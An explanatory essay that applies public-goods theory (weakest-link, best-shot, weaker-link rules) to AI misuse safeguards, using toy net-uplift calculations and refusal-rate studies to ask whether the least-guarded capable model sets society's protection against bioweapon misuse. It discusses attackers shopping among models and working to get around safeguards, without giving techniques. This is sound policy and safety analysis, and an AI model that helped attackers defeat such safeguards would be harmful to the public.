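# Whether the least-guarded AI model sets the level of protection against mass-casualty misuse

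## Safeguards as a public good and the three ways contributions combine

Large AI models can explain a good deal of chemistry, biology and computer security. Explanations that help a student or a vaccine researcher could also help someone who wants to kill many people, so developers use **misuse safeguards**, which are measures that stop people from getting dangerous help from a model. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that block some requests and answers, check who is behind an account, and sometimes offer a capable version only to vetted customers. Each developer largely decides how strong its safeguards are, and some go much further than others.

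Someone turned away by one developer can therefore try the next. The least-guarded model may then set the level of protection for everyone, or the care other developers take may still make a difference. Which is true depends on how separate efforts combine, a problem economists were already studying in the 1980s.

Applying their work here requires two more terms. **Uplift** is how much a model, if it helped fully, would raise an attacker's chance of success compared with using no model. If a group would succeed one time in a hundred using books and the internet, and three times in a hundred with a fully cooperative model, the uplift is two percentage points. A stricter filter doesn't change the uplift, but it reduces how much of it reaches the attacker. An **open-weight model** is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that encode what the model has learned,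 so that anyone can run or alter it and the developer cannot withdraw it. Account checks on the developer's own servers don't affect copies running elsewhere.

### Who pays and who benefits

The developer bears the full cost of its safeguards. Staff have to build them, filters use computing power on every request, and a biologist whom a filter wrongly blocks may take her subscription elsewhere. The benefit, a lower chance of a mass-casualty attack, goes to everyone the attack might have harmed, including people who have never used the model and people who pay a competitor.

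The absence of an attack is what economists call a **public good**, because it benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it, and one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compares public goods with three other kinds. An oil reserve is a private good, because its owners can keep others out and burning the oil uses it up. An academic journal is a club good, because its owners can restrict access but one reader does not use it up. Ocean fish are a common good, because they are open to all but can run out. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are also public goods.

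The public good here is protection, and a safeguard is a means of providing it. A filter is private property, and its developer may keep the design secret, but it can still supply a public good. Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish a core good from the tools that supply it. They count computing power, research funding and specialist talent among the resources for safety work that are both scarce and easy to withhold.

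Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because each company bears its own costs but can't capture the whole benefit. In a hypothetical case, a stricter filter costs its developer $10 million a year and lowers the expected harm from attacks by $200 million a year across the world. If the developer would bear 2 percent of that harm, through lawsuits, lost reputation and danger to its own staff, the filter saves it only $4 million. The developer therefore loses $6 million a year by installing a filter that benefits the world far more than it costs. A rival that installs nothing gets the same reduction in danger and keeps its $10 million, which economists call **free riding**.

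The conclusion depends on the developer's share of the harm. A developer that expected to bear more than 5 percent would buy the filter out of self-interest. Mancur Olson's classic *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) uses the term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to supply a public good regardless of what others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states may play this role in AI safety, but add that great powers acting separately may also speed up the race between them.

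The calculation also assumes that the filter lowers harm by $200 million whatever other developers do. If attackers switch to a rival's unguarded model, the filter may prevent almost none of that harm; if the rival's model is useless to them, it may prevent all of it. Estimating how badly the market fails therefore requires knowing how developers' contributions combine.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

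The American economist Jack Hirshleifer took up this problem in 1983. The standard theory assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals put in, and he pointed out that it need not be. Let x_i stand for the contribution of member i of a community of I members, and X for the amount that everyone then enjoys. He distinguished three rules:

- Summation: X = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_I
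- Weakest-link: X = min(x_1, x_2, …, x_I)
- Best-shot: X = max(x_1, x_2, …, x_I)

Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions follow the summation rule. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) explains that one country's cuts are not enough if the others keep polluting, but that a ton of emissions cut in any country counts the same.

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so the height of that dike determines everyone's protection. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* collects several later examples, including a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship and a pretty village that one eyesore spoils.

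Best-shot is the opposite case. In Hirshleifer's example, many batteries may fire at a single missile headed for a city, and one hit saves everyone. Econ Focus uses an asteroid instead, where one successful interception protects the whole planet and further rockets add nothing.

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian's paper on the reliability of computer systems, illustrates all three rules with a besieged city. The city's defence may depend on the strength of a single wall, to which every builder adds; on the height of the wall at its lowest point; or, where there are several walls, on the height of the highest. The builders may work equally hard in all three cases, but the rule determines how their work affects safety.

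Three contributors who give 2, 5 and 9 units make the difference plain.

| Rule | Total | Added by one more unit from the contributor of 2 | Added by one more unit from the contributor of 5 | Added by one more unit from the contributor of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weakest-link | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under summation, an extra unit adds the same protection whoever contributes it, so a planner would ask whoever can provide it most cheaply. Under the weakest-link rule, only the contributor of 2 can raise protection alone, and only until he reaches 5, after which he and the contributor of 5 must increase together. Ten of the sixteen units add nothing, since the contributors of 5 and 9 could both drop to 2 without making anyone less safe. Under best-shot, only the largest contribution counts. The contributor of 5 would have to add more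 than four units to raise protection, and he and the contributor of 2 could both stop contributing without lowering it.

If a careful developer makes its safeguards even stricter, the change may therefore be useful, pointless or decisive, depending on how contributions combine. The combination rule also affects the temptation to free ride. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected free riding to be least tempting under the weakest-link rule and most tempting under the best-shot rule, and their laboratory subjects behaved as predicted.

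Hirshleifer's 1983 article on the weakest-link rule plotted the contributions of two people, A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical, with curves joining the combinations that leave a person equally satisfied. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a three-page correction, corrects one diagram that had understated how strict the rule is. Wherever A gives less than B, the total equals A's contribution, so a larger contribution from B makes no difference to A. A's curves in that region must therefore be straight vertical lines, and B's curves must be straight horizontal lines where B gives less. The mistake does not affect the 1983 argument, since the predicted outcome is still the highest level at which the two are willing to match each other.

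The useful part of the correction is what Hirshleifer salvaged from the faulty drawing. It would have been nearly right, he wrote, for cases between summation and weakest-link. He described these by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight:

X = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_I x_I

This is summation if every weight is 1, and weakest-link if w_1, the weight on the smallest contribution, is 1 and the rest are zero. If the weights fall gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest, the result is a **weaker-link** rule, under which low contributions carry more weight than high ones but do not alone decide the total. For example, if the contributions are 2, 5 and 9 and their weights are 1, ½ and ¼, the total is 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75. One more unit from the smallest contributor adds 1, from the middle one ½ and from the largest ¼. Best-shot is outside this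 family because it puts all the weight on the largest contribution. In these terms, people who think the least-guarded AI model alone sets the level of protection and people who think it only matters most disagree about whether the later weights are zero.

Brooks criticises the island example, noting that an anxious islander can build a dike around all of his own land, including the inland border. He takes a square island that two people share equally. Each has a coastline two sides long, and closing off the inland border adds a third. An islander who builds all three lengths stays dry even if his neighbour builds nothing, so the two have different amounts of protection, which the weakest-link rule does not allow. Building separately is wasteful, because if the neighbour later dikes his own coast, the pair will have built five lengths where a joint dike around the island needs four. The weakest-link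 rule thus holds only where people cannot protect themselves privately at a bearable cost.

The objection has less force for AI misuse than for Anarchia, because a developer that guards its model well does not protect its customers or its country from an attack planned with a rival's model. The objection still has some force, though, since a country that stockpiles vaccines has built something like an inland dike.

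### The three rules applied to AI safety

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and institutions in China, the United States and elsewhere, applies the typology to AI. It defines "AI safety" as measures against accidents, misuse and other harms, and matches different parts of AI safety to different rules.

They class common standards for assessing the safety of AI systems as summation, which they call "aggregate efforts". They compare this to controlling the gases that damage the ozone layer, which needed both the countries that made the gases and the countries that used them to take part. They class basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link. They argue that unsafe development in any one place could endanger everybody, much as a disease that appears in one country crosses borders, so every jurisdiction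 where people build or deploy AI needs a minimum of both. They class fundamental technical advances, such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), as best-shot. Only one team has to make the discovery, and everyone can then use it.

These assignments are plausible, but each rests on an analogy made in a few sentences, without a model or data. The boundaries between the categories are also less firm than the headings suggest. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", the movement of developers to places with lighter rules, under aggregate efforts, but that concern is about the lowest standard and so belongs under the weakest link. Their weakest-link case also concerns jurisdictions, whereas an attacker chooses among models, and two developers in one country may guard theirs very differently.

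None of the three assignments deals with misuse safeguards as such, but the scheme helps to separate inventing a safeguard from installing it. Inventing a better filter looks like best-shot, because once one laboratory has worked out the method and published it, the others can copy it. Developers also have less reason to withhold this kind of work. Much safety research makes models more capable as well, which gives rivals a reason to keep it to themselves, but Blomquist and colleagues list tools that detect harmful content, and access controls, among the work that developers can clearly separate from advances in capability. But every developer must install the filter on its own model, at its own expense, and the three rules give such different answers about these installed safeguards.

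The authors caution that calling safety a global public good makes everyone responsible for it, which may weaken the claim that the few developers and states at the frontier are responsible. They also fear that companies will invest less in advances they expect to have to share.

### Floods and attackers

The sea around Anarchia presses on every dike at once, so it automatically comes in over the lowest one. A person who wants help with a weapon makes one attempt at a time and has to find the least-guarded model.

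Three sites have 2, 5 and 9 units of protection, and a storm strikes one of them at random. On average it meets 16 ÷ 3, or about 5.3 units, and an extra unit at any site raises that average by a third of a unit. This is the summation rule divided by three. An attacker who knows the figures instead goes to the first site and meets 2 units, and extra protection at the others does not hinder him. The attacker's knowledge alone changes the rule from a sum to a minimum.

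Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the corresponding problem for a defender with a limited budget. The best policy against chance events such as earthquakes is to concentrate money on the priority sites where it has the highest impact, while the best policy against adversaries such as terrorists is to spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable site.

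Terrorism researchers have adopted the weakest-link idea for this reason. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2009), in *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link*, compare a terrorist campaign to a rising sea "probing for a weak point". They also cite the Irish Republican Army's statement, after its Brighton hotel bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, that she would have to be lucky every time and the IRA only once. In their model, a government must hold every target to succeed, while the terrorists need to win only one. If the government divides 90 units of spending evenly among nine equal targets, each gets 10, and an attacker who spends 11 on any one of them gets through. The model has a single defender covering all the targets, whereas AI developers are separate defenders, and none can order another to strengthen its safeguards.

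An adversary also decides how hard to try. Varian models the chance that a system fails as depending on the attacker's effort minus the defender's. If the defender's cost of effort, relative to his potential loss, is lower than the attacker's cost relative to his potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to deter him. If it is higher, the defender has to do everything he can and the attacker keeps trying. Imperfect protection can therefore be enough against people who can be discouraged, but someone bent on mass murder may value success too highly to be deterred.

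A determined attacker wants a model that is capable as well as weakly guarded. A model that refuses nothing but has little knowledge of chemistry is of no use to him, and he may do better to spend a month getting around the safeguards of one with extensive knowledge.

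## How an attacker's choice of model combines separate safeguards

A short calculation shows when an attacker's choice among AI models leads to the weakest-link rule and when it leads to a different result. Its round numbers are invented for illustration and don't describe any real system.

### Net uplift

Let u_i stand for the uplift of model i in percentage points, and s_i for the share of that uplift that its safeguards deny the attacker. The share runs from 0, where the safeguards stop nothing, to 1, where they stop everything. What the attacker can still get is the **net uplift**:

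net uplift of model i = (1 − s_i) × u_i

Suppose that the attacker would have no chance without a model, so that his chance of success equals the net uplift of the model he uses. If he knows the figures, can use any model and makes one attempt, he takes the model with the highest net uplift, which is his **best option**. The risk R is then

R = max over all i of (1 − s_i) × u_i

If every model offers the same uplift u, this becomes R = u × (1 − min s_i). The attacker chooses the model whose safeguards deny the smallest share of the uplift, so the other models' safeguards don't affect the risk. This is Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, with safeguards as the contributions. The rule no longer follows if uplift differs from model to model, because the model that denies the smallest share may offer little uplift.

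The share s_i differs from the rate at which a model refuses requests, which a developer can easily count, because s_i also depends on the task and on the attacker's persistence. Suppose that an attack fails unless the attacker has the answers to five questions, and that a filter blocks each question half the time. An attacker who asks each question once gets all five answers about 3 percent of the time, so the filter denies about 97 percent of the uplift. An attacker who tries ten wordings of each question, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being blocked, gets all five answers more than 99 percent of the time, so the same filter denies almost none of the uplift.

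An attacker might have three models to choose from. Model A is the strongest and has strict safeguards. Model B is nearly as strong and has looser safeguards. Model C is a weaker open-weight model whose users can remove any safeguards it came with.

| Model | Uplift (points) | Share denied | Net uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| B | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| C (open-weight) | 3 | 0% | 3 |

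The attacker picks B, which gives him 4 points, though C is the least guarded. Choosing C would give him 3, and choosing at random would give him 2.5 on average.

### Strengthening a safeguard and removing one

If B's developer raises the share it denies from 50 to 90 percent, B leaves only 0.8 points and the attacker moves to C. The risk falls only from 4 to 3, because C still leaves 3 points. Once B's safeguards deny more than 62.5 percent, B leaves less than C (0.375 × 8 = 3), and strengthening them further doesn't reduce the risk while C is available.

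The benefit of keeping C off the market depends on how well B is guarded. If nobody had released C, the risk would still be 4, because the attacker is using B. If B also denied 90 percent, the absence of C would lower the risk from 3 to 0.8. Strengthening B alone lowers the risk by 1 point and keeping C off the market alone does not lower it, but doing both lowers it by 3.2 points. Testing each measure separately and adding up the results would badly underestimate their combined effect.

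If A's developer raises the share denied from 95 to 99 percent, the risk stays at 4, because the attacker wasn't using A anyway. But if the developer removed A's safeguards, A would offer the full 10 points and the risk would rise from 4 to 10. The existing safeguards therefore prevent 6 points of risk, even though strengthening them would prevent no more. Showing that a stronger safeguard on A would be useless does not show that the existing ones are.

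A's developer could relax somewhat before the attacker took any interest. A becomes the best option once it denies less than 60 percent, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is A's **matching level**, the share denied at which a model's net uplift equals the highest net uplift among the other models. If M is that highest figure, then

matching level of model i = 1 − M / u_i

For A this gives 1 − 4/10, or 60 percent. For B, whose best alternative is C, it gives 1 − 3/8, or 62.5 percent. B's safeguards deny only 50 percent, so the attacker chooses B. For C the result is negative, which means C would not be the best option even if its safeguards denied nothing.

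Since u_i is in the denominator, a stronger model has a higher matching level. If A's developer copied B's safeguard level of 50 percent, A would leave 5 points and replace B as the attacker's best option. Because the same safeguards leave more risk on a stronger model, a model whose capability grows needs stricter safeguards to keep its risk from rising.

A's matching level also depends on what other developers do. If B goes to 90 percent, the best alternative to A falls from 4 points to 3, and A's matching level rises from 60 to 70 percent. Suppose A's developer had already relaxed to 65 percent, which was harmless while B was lax. A would now leave 3.5 points and be the attacker's best option, which would cancel half of the one-point reduction from B's change.

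Even in this model, strengthening A beyond the matching level can also reduce risk when nobody knows exactly how well its safeguards work, if the new measure prevents a failure large enough to push A below that level. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that A's safeguards deny 95 percent, and a one in ten chance that attackers know a trick that cuts this to 20 percent. On average the safeguards deny 87.5 percent, far more than the 60 percent at which A matches B. But when the trick works, A leaves 8 points, so the average risk is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4. Closing off the trick would bring it down to 4.

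### Attackers who try more than one model

Taking the maximum assumes that the attacker settles on one model and makes one attempt. Suppose instead that he makes three attempts, one with each model, with independent chances of success of 0.5, 4 and 3 percent. The chance that all three fail is 0.995 × 0.96 × 0.97, or about 92.7 percent, so he succeeds at least once about 7.3 percent of the time. This is more than any one model would give him and close to 7.5 percent, the sum of the three net uplifts. When the individual chances are small and independent, the combined chance is very close to their sum.

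Treating the attempts as independent is a strong assumption. An attacker who fails because he is clumsy in the laboratory will probably fail in the same way whichever model advises him, so three attempts will give him little more chance of success than one. He may also not get three attempts. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), a study of how to spread defences over possible terrorist targets, allows the attacker only one attack because it might exhaust his resources or lead to his capture.

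An attacker might also consult several models and attack once. Suppose that each model either refuses or helps fully, and that A refuses 95 percent of the time and B half the time. The attacker tries A first, then B if A refuses, then C if B also refuses. His chance of success is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 8 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 3, or about 5.7 percent. The table gives the risk in percent for each kind of attacker, first with the current safeguards and then after each of three separate changes.

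| Attacker | Safeguards as they are | A denies 100% | B denies 90% | A denies nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the best option once | 4 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Asks A, then B, then C, and attacks once | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 10 |
| Attacks once with each model | 7.3 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 16.2 |

Perfecting A's safeguards helps a little against the second and third attackers, but strengthening B always helps more. Removing A's safeguards is by far the most damaging change against all three. This ranking therefore holds for all three attackers, while the claim that another layer on A adds no protection holds only for an attacker who uses his best option and stops. These cases don't cover an attacker who uses several models within one project, with one filling the gaps another left.

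### Between the minimum and the sum

The attacker who works down the list and the attacker who strikes three times each create a risk between the largest net uplift and the sum of all net uplifts. Economists have studied such in-between rules as weaker-link goods. *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett 2006) treats preventing invasive species as a weaker-link good.

The economist Richard Cornes extended Hirshleifer's theory in 1993, and Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, work with a formula that replaces Hirshleifer's ranking of contributions with a single adjustable number, ρ:

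X = (β_1 x_1^ρ + β_2 x_2^ρ + … + β_n x_n^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The β's are positive weights, one for each contributor. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ falls below 1, low contributions count for more, and as it goes to minus infinity the total approaches the minimum. As ρ rises above 1, high contributions count for more, and as it goes to infinity the total approaches the maximum.

The table shows the effect using the contributions of 2, 5 and 9 from the earlier example. Each now has a weight of one third, so ρ = 1 gives their average instead of their sum. The last three columns give, for each person, the rate at which a small extra contribution raises the total.

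| ρ | Total | Rate for the contributor of 2 | Rate for the contributor of 5 | Rate for the contributor of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 3.70 | 1.14 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| −5 | 2.49 | 1.23 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| minus infinity | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At ρ = −1, extra effort by the smallest contributor does about twenty times as much good as extra effort by the largest, though the largest contributor's effort still helps. At ρ = −5, the largest contributor's extra effort does almost no good. The scale between "only the minimum counts" and "the minimum counts most" is therefore continuous, and a rule can formally be a weaker-link rule while behaving almost exactly like a weakest-link rule.

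When ρ is negative and any contribution is zero, Cornes and Hartley set the total at zero. Applying the formula directly to the share that each AI model denies would therefore let a single unguarded model wipe out all protection, even if it provided no more information than a school textbook. The formula works better with net uplifts, which already take capability into account, and with an exponent of 1 or more, because a higher number now means more danger. With net uplifts of 0.5, 4 and 3 for A, B and C and weights of one, an exponent of 1 gives the sum, 7.5, an exponent of 2 gives about 5, and an infinite exponent gives the maximum, 4. At an exponent of 2, a small cut in B's net uplift lowers the risk by about 80 percent of the cut, a cut in C's by 60 percent and a cut in A's by 10 percent. The exponent of 2 only illustrates a case between the sum and the maximum and isn't based on how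 attackers behave.

Protection depends on the lowest share of attempts that any model denies, and risk depends on the highest share that any model lets through. If the lowest share denied is 50 percent, the highest share let through is also 50 percent. The defenders therefore face a weakest-link problem and the attackers a best-shot problem, because attackers need only one model to serve them. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, find that a defender who must hold every front gets a payoff of zero when there are many fronts, even with an advantage on each, and sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

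Having more developers weakens protection in another way. Varian shows that systems governed by the weakest link become less reliable as more people become responsible for them. If contributors come at random from some population, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome, and that person determines the result. Each new AI developer likewise raises the chance that one of them is careless, but a new developer's carelessness affects the attacker's best option only if its model is capable enough to compete with the others.

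The rule also affects how much each contributor chooses to give. Under the exact weakest-link rule, Cornes and Hartley find a range of stable outcomes. In each, everyone gives the same amount, which can be anywhere from zero to what the least eager contributor would choose if all the others gave the same. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the highest of these amounts. Cornes and Hartley reply that experiments have not supported the idea that people reliably pick the outcome that is best for everyone.

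They also study the weaker-link rule, which is close to the weakest-link rule but not the same. It has only one stable outcome, which is generally worse than the best weakest-link outcome when contributors are identical. In one of their examples, each person divides an income of 100 between private spending and a public good, with equal weight on both. The best weakest-link outcome is for each person to give 50. In the stable outcome of the weaker-link rule, each gives about 33 in a group of two and about 9 in a group of ten. If all ten gave one more unit, the public good would rise by one, but a person who gives one more unit alone bears its full cost and raises the public good by only about a tenth. If AI safeguards combine in this way, developers who consider only their own interest may stop far short of a level they would all have been glad to match. However, the example assumes identical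 contributors, and AI developers differ greatly.

### Published models of attackers who switch targets

An attacker's choice among AI models resembles a terrorist's choice among targets, which researchers have long modelled. In the model Bier developed with the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, a defender first spreads resources over several sites. The attacker sees this allocation and strikes the site with the highest a_i × p_i, where a_i is the value to the attacker of a successful attack on site i and p_i is its chance of success. If a_i is instead uplift and p_i is the share that the safeguards let through, the product is net uplift. Bier argues that defenders should hedge because they do not know the attacker's values. Earlier models had advised protecting only the few sites that looked most attractive, which works badly if the defender has guessed wrong. A developer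 unsure which model attackers will find most useful has a similar reason to keep a margin above its matching level.

*Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, which builds on the same model, lists three aims for a defender: protecting against attacks, deterring them, or deflecting them to less important targets. Deflection works differently for AI than in Bier's model. When each site in that model has its own owner, an owner who strengthens his defences pushes the attacker towards his neighbours, who then strengthen theirs. Bier calls this a "security race", in which everyone ends up spending too much. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) describes the same wasteful race between countries, each of which deflects attacks to the others.

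An AI developer's safeguards give it no such protection from an attack, but they can protect it from blame and lawsuits. Suppose A's safeguards denied only 55 percent, leaving 4.5 points and making A the attacker's best option. Raising that to 65 percent would lower the risk to the public by only half a point, from 4.5 to 4, because the attacker would move to B. But it would keep A's developer from having helped a mass murderer. Fear of blame therefore works against free riding and might lead developers to add more protection than the fall in public risk alone would justify. The strength of this effect depends on whether anyone could trace an attack to a particular AI model. Models of how attackers choose targets can leave this question out because everyone can see which building was hit.

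Bier also finds that defending a site further may send the attacker to one whose loss would hurt more, so the defender may do better to leave some resources unspent. This cannot happen in the net-uplift formula, because lowering one number in a list never raises the largest. But it can happen if the attacker ranks the models differently from the public. Suppose he finds an open-weight model a nuisance to install and run, and so treats C's 3 points as 1.5. If B denies 75 percent of its uplift, 2 points remain, and he uses B. If B's developer then raises the share to 87.5 percent, only 1 point remains, so he switches to C and the risk rises from 2 to 3. Bier similarly warns that protecting some targets could drive terrorists to methods that are harder or less spectacular but more lethal. The example assumes an attacker who is influenced more by inconvenience than by his chance of success, and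 how common such attackers are is an empirical question.

Another of her results probably doesn't carry over to AI. She finds that a defender gains by making its defences public, because it can then steer the attacker towards the sites where he will do least damage. Separate AI developers don't steer attackers this way. In the three-model example, a fully informed attacker gets 4 points and an uninformed one averages 2.5, so a published comparison of how well each model's safeguards hold up would help attackers, whatever its other benefits.

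### Deterrence, detection and effort

The attacker in the formula always attacks and only decides which model to use. In a later version of her model, Bier gives the attacker an opportunity cost K, which covers the resources he spends, the retaliation he expects and anything else he gives up. He attacks only if his best option is worth more than K. Suppose K is equivalent to a 3.5 percent chance of success. With B at 50 percent, his best option has a 4 percent chance of success, so he attacks. With B at 90 percent, his best option is C, which has a 3 percent chance, so he does not attack. Strengthening B therefore removes 4 percentage points of risk, instead of the 1 point it removes when he always attacks.

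If K is equivalent to 5 percent, he is already deterred, so new safeguards have no effect, but removing A's safeguards would offer him 10 points and bring him back. Bier finds the same pattern for optimal spending on defence, which rises and then falls as K increases. Defences are most useful against attackers who are close to giving up. She reads the September 11 attacks as a sign that al-Qaeda's opportunity cost was lower than people had believed, which explains the sudden rise in defence spending. Someone set on mass murder may have a very low K.

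The formula also omits detection. A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice a suspicious customer, close his account and call the police. Nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private computer. Suppose that B's developer would catch and stop the attacker 30 percent of the time. B's 4 points are then worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to him, and he prefers C. Monitoring affects this choice as much as raising the share that B denies from 50 to 65 percent would. Its overall effect may be larger, because an attacker who tries A and B before C risks arrest each time.

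The formula also treats s_i as fixed, though an attacker can work to weaken a safeguard. In Mathews and Lowenberg's model, a state sets the level of security at two sites, and a terrorist then chooses which to attack, if either, and how many resources to commit. They prove that more security at a site always lowers what the terrorist can gain there, even after he adjusts his effort. A stricter filter should likewise always lower what an attacker can gain from a model, but effort can change which model offers the most. Suppose that a month's work on ways around the safeguards cuts the share denied from 95 to 40 percent at A and from 50 to 30 percent at B. A then leaves 6 points, B leaves 5.6 and C still leaves 3, so an attacker willing to do that work does best with A, which had the strictest safeguards.

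Some measures reduce risk whichever model an attacker uses. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, distinguishes spending that guards a single site from spending on borders, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which can protect every site. If a measure of the second kind halved every attack's chance of success, it would cut the risk in the example from 4 to 2 and, unlike any developer's safeguard, would still work after the attacker switched models.

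The formula also assumes that an attacker refused by one model will always try the next. Mathews and Lowenberg review evidence that terrorists switch methods when one is blocked, for instance by taking hostages instead of hijacking aircraft after airports installed metal detectors, but many attackers might give up.

The formula's largest simplification may be that it measures uplift on a smooth scale. It treats a model with 3 points as three-tenths as useful as a model with 10, but a weapons project may fail completely unless the attacker gets past every difficult step. If C can't help with the last step, its uplift is zero, however well it answers questions about the earlier ones. Strengthening B to 90 percent would then reduce the risk to 0.8 instead of 3, so B's developer could remove most of the danger alone. If C can help with the last step, the same change removes only a quarter of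 the risk.

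## The view that the least-guarded capable model sets the level

Several organisations that test AI safeguards describe something close to Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, though they don't use his name for it. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, subtitled its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Frontier models are the most capable of their time. In the accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) warn that terrorists stopped by one model "could potentially shop around for another one that will happily assist them".

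FAR.AI describes a refused attacker who tries one model after another until he settles for something less harmful, attracts enough attention for security staff to catch him, or finds a model that complies. It concludes that safety depends greatly on the least-guarded group of models that are both accessible and at the frontier. This claim is narrower than the subtitle because it excludes old models, even those that refuse nothing, and capable models that the attacker can't access.

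Google DeepMind has made a similar claim about its own safeguards in its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out what the company will do as its models acquire dangerous capabilities. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) reproduces the relevant passages of the September 2025 version. In one, DeepMind expects "certain mitigations" to reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". In another, it applies the same reasoning to security against the theft of a model's parameters. The reasoning is strongest there, since a thief needs a copy from only one company. In the February 2025 version, DeepMind went further and warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it later removed that line.

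The fullest statement of the argument is an older article, *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025). Steven Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, wrote it for the legal and security site Lawfare a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that this model would significantly help people with only basic training to make and use biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. Adler points out that a company's precautions bind only that company. No American law required other developers to do the same, and they were not far behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model four months after OpenAI previewed it.

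Adler chose DeepSeek as his example because anyone can download its models, nobody can enforce safeguards on the downloaded copies, and American law has little power over the company. Anthropic had tested DeepSeek's early 2025 model and called it the most worrying model it had examined. The model had few if any guardrails on bioweapons questions, though it was not yet highly capable in that field. Adler grants that Anthropic had an incentive to say this. He asks what happens when a model with the same lack of guardrails is as capable as Claude Opus 4. He splits the answer into two tasks, working out which safeguards are good enough and getting every relevant developer to use them, and calls the second "the adoption problem".

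The argument assumes that several models are capable enough to help with an attack, that safeguards differ between developers, that the attacker knows which models are poorly guarded and can easily access them, and that nobody can withdraw those models. The difference in safeguards is the best documented of these assumptions.

### How far safeguards differ

In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among flagship models, and two models' safeguards did not fail.

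In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether a model refuses when someone just asks. They put 398 questions on dangerous or easily misused biology to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. By their standard, a model open to the general public should refuse every question. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6 percent to 96.4 percent. The highest rate for an open-weight model was 47.1 percent, far below the rates of the most cautious closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters.

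They also found that an attacker would gain little by trying several models. The least cautious model alone answered 379 of the 398 questions, or 95.2 percent. Adding a second model brought the total to 384, using six brought it to 388, and further models added nothing. Cautious models mostly refused the same questions as permissive ones, plus others. On this measure, the 52 models together behave almost exactly as the weakest-link rule predicts.

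The pattern was weaker among the leading closed models. Marshall and colleagues retested four of them, from four developers, on 2 July 2026. Together the four answered about 60 percent of the questions, and the strictest added nothing to that total. The other three together answered 9.3 percent more questions than the most permissive one alone. If only those four models existed, the most permissive would matter most but would not fully determine the level of protection, which is closer to a weaker-link rule.

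These refusal rates don't measure uplift, because Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive answer, right or wrong, and did not try to get around refusals. They call their figures an upper limit on access to information.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body that evaluates AI models, found similar differences when it tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai soon after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. Differences persisted into November, when the developer of a model called Beam published its own results on SecureBio's test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 64.6 percent of the dangerous questions, more than 11 of the 12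 other models compared.

Nationality doesn't explain the whole gap. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and they gave failing overall grades to one American, one Chinese and one European developer. The highest grade was a C+. The index covers many topics besides misuse, including company governance and military work, so it is only indirect evidence about safeguards.

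### Whether the poorly guarded models are capable enough

The models that refuse least are often not the most capable. In SecureBio's test, almost all the models with the lowest scores were older, smaller or open-weight. One developer's refusal rates ranged from 28 percent for an older model to over 90 percent for its strongest ones, because it reserved its strictest safeguards for them. The model that answered 95 percent of the questions may have answered many of them badly.

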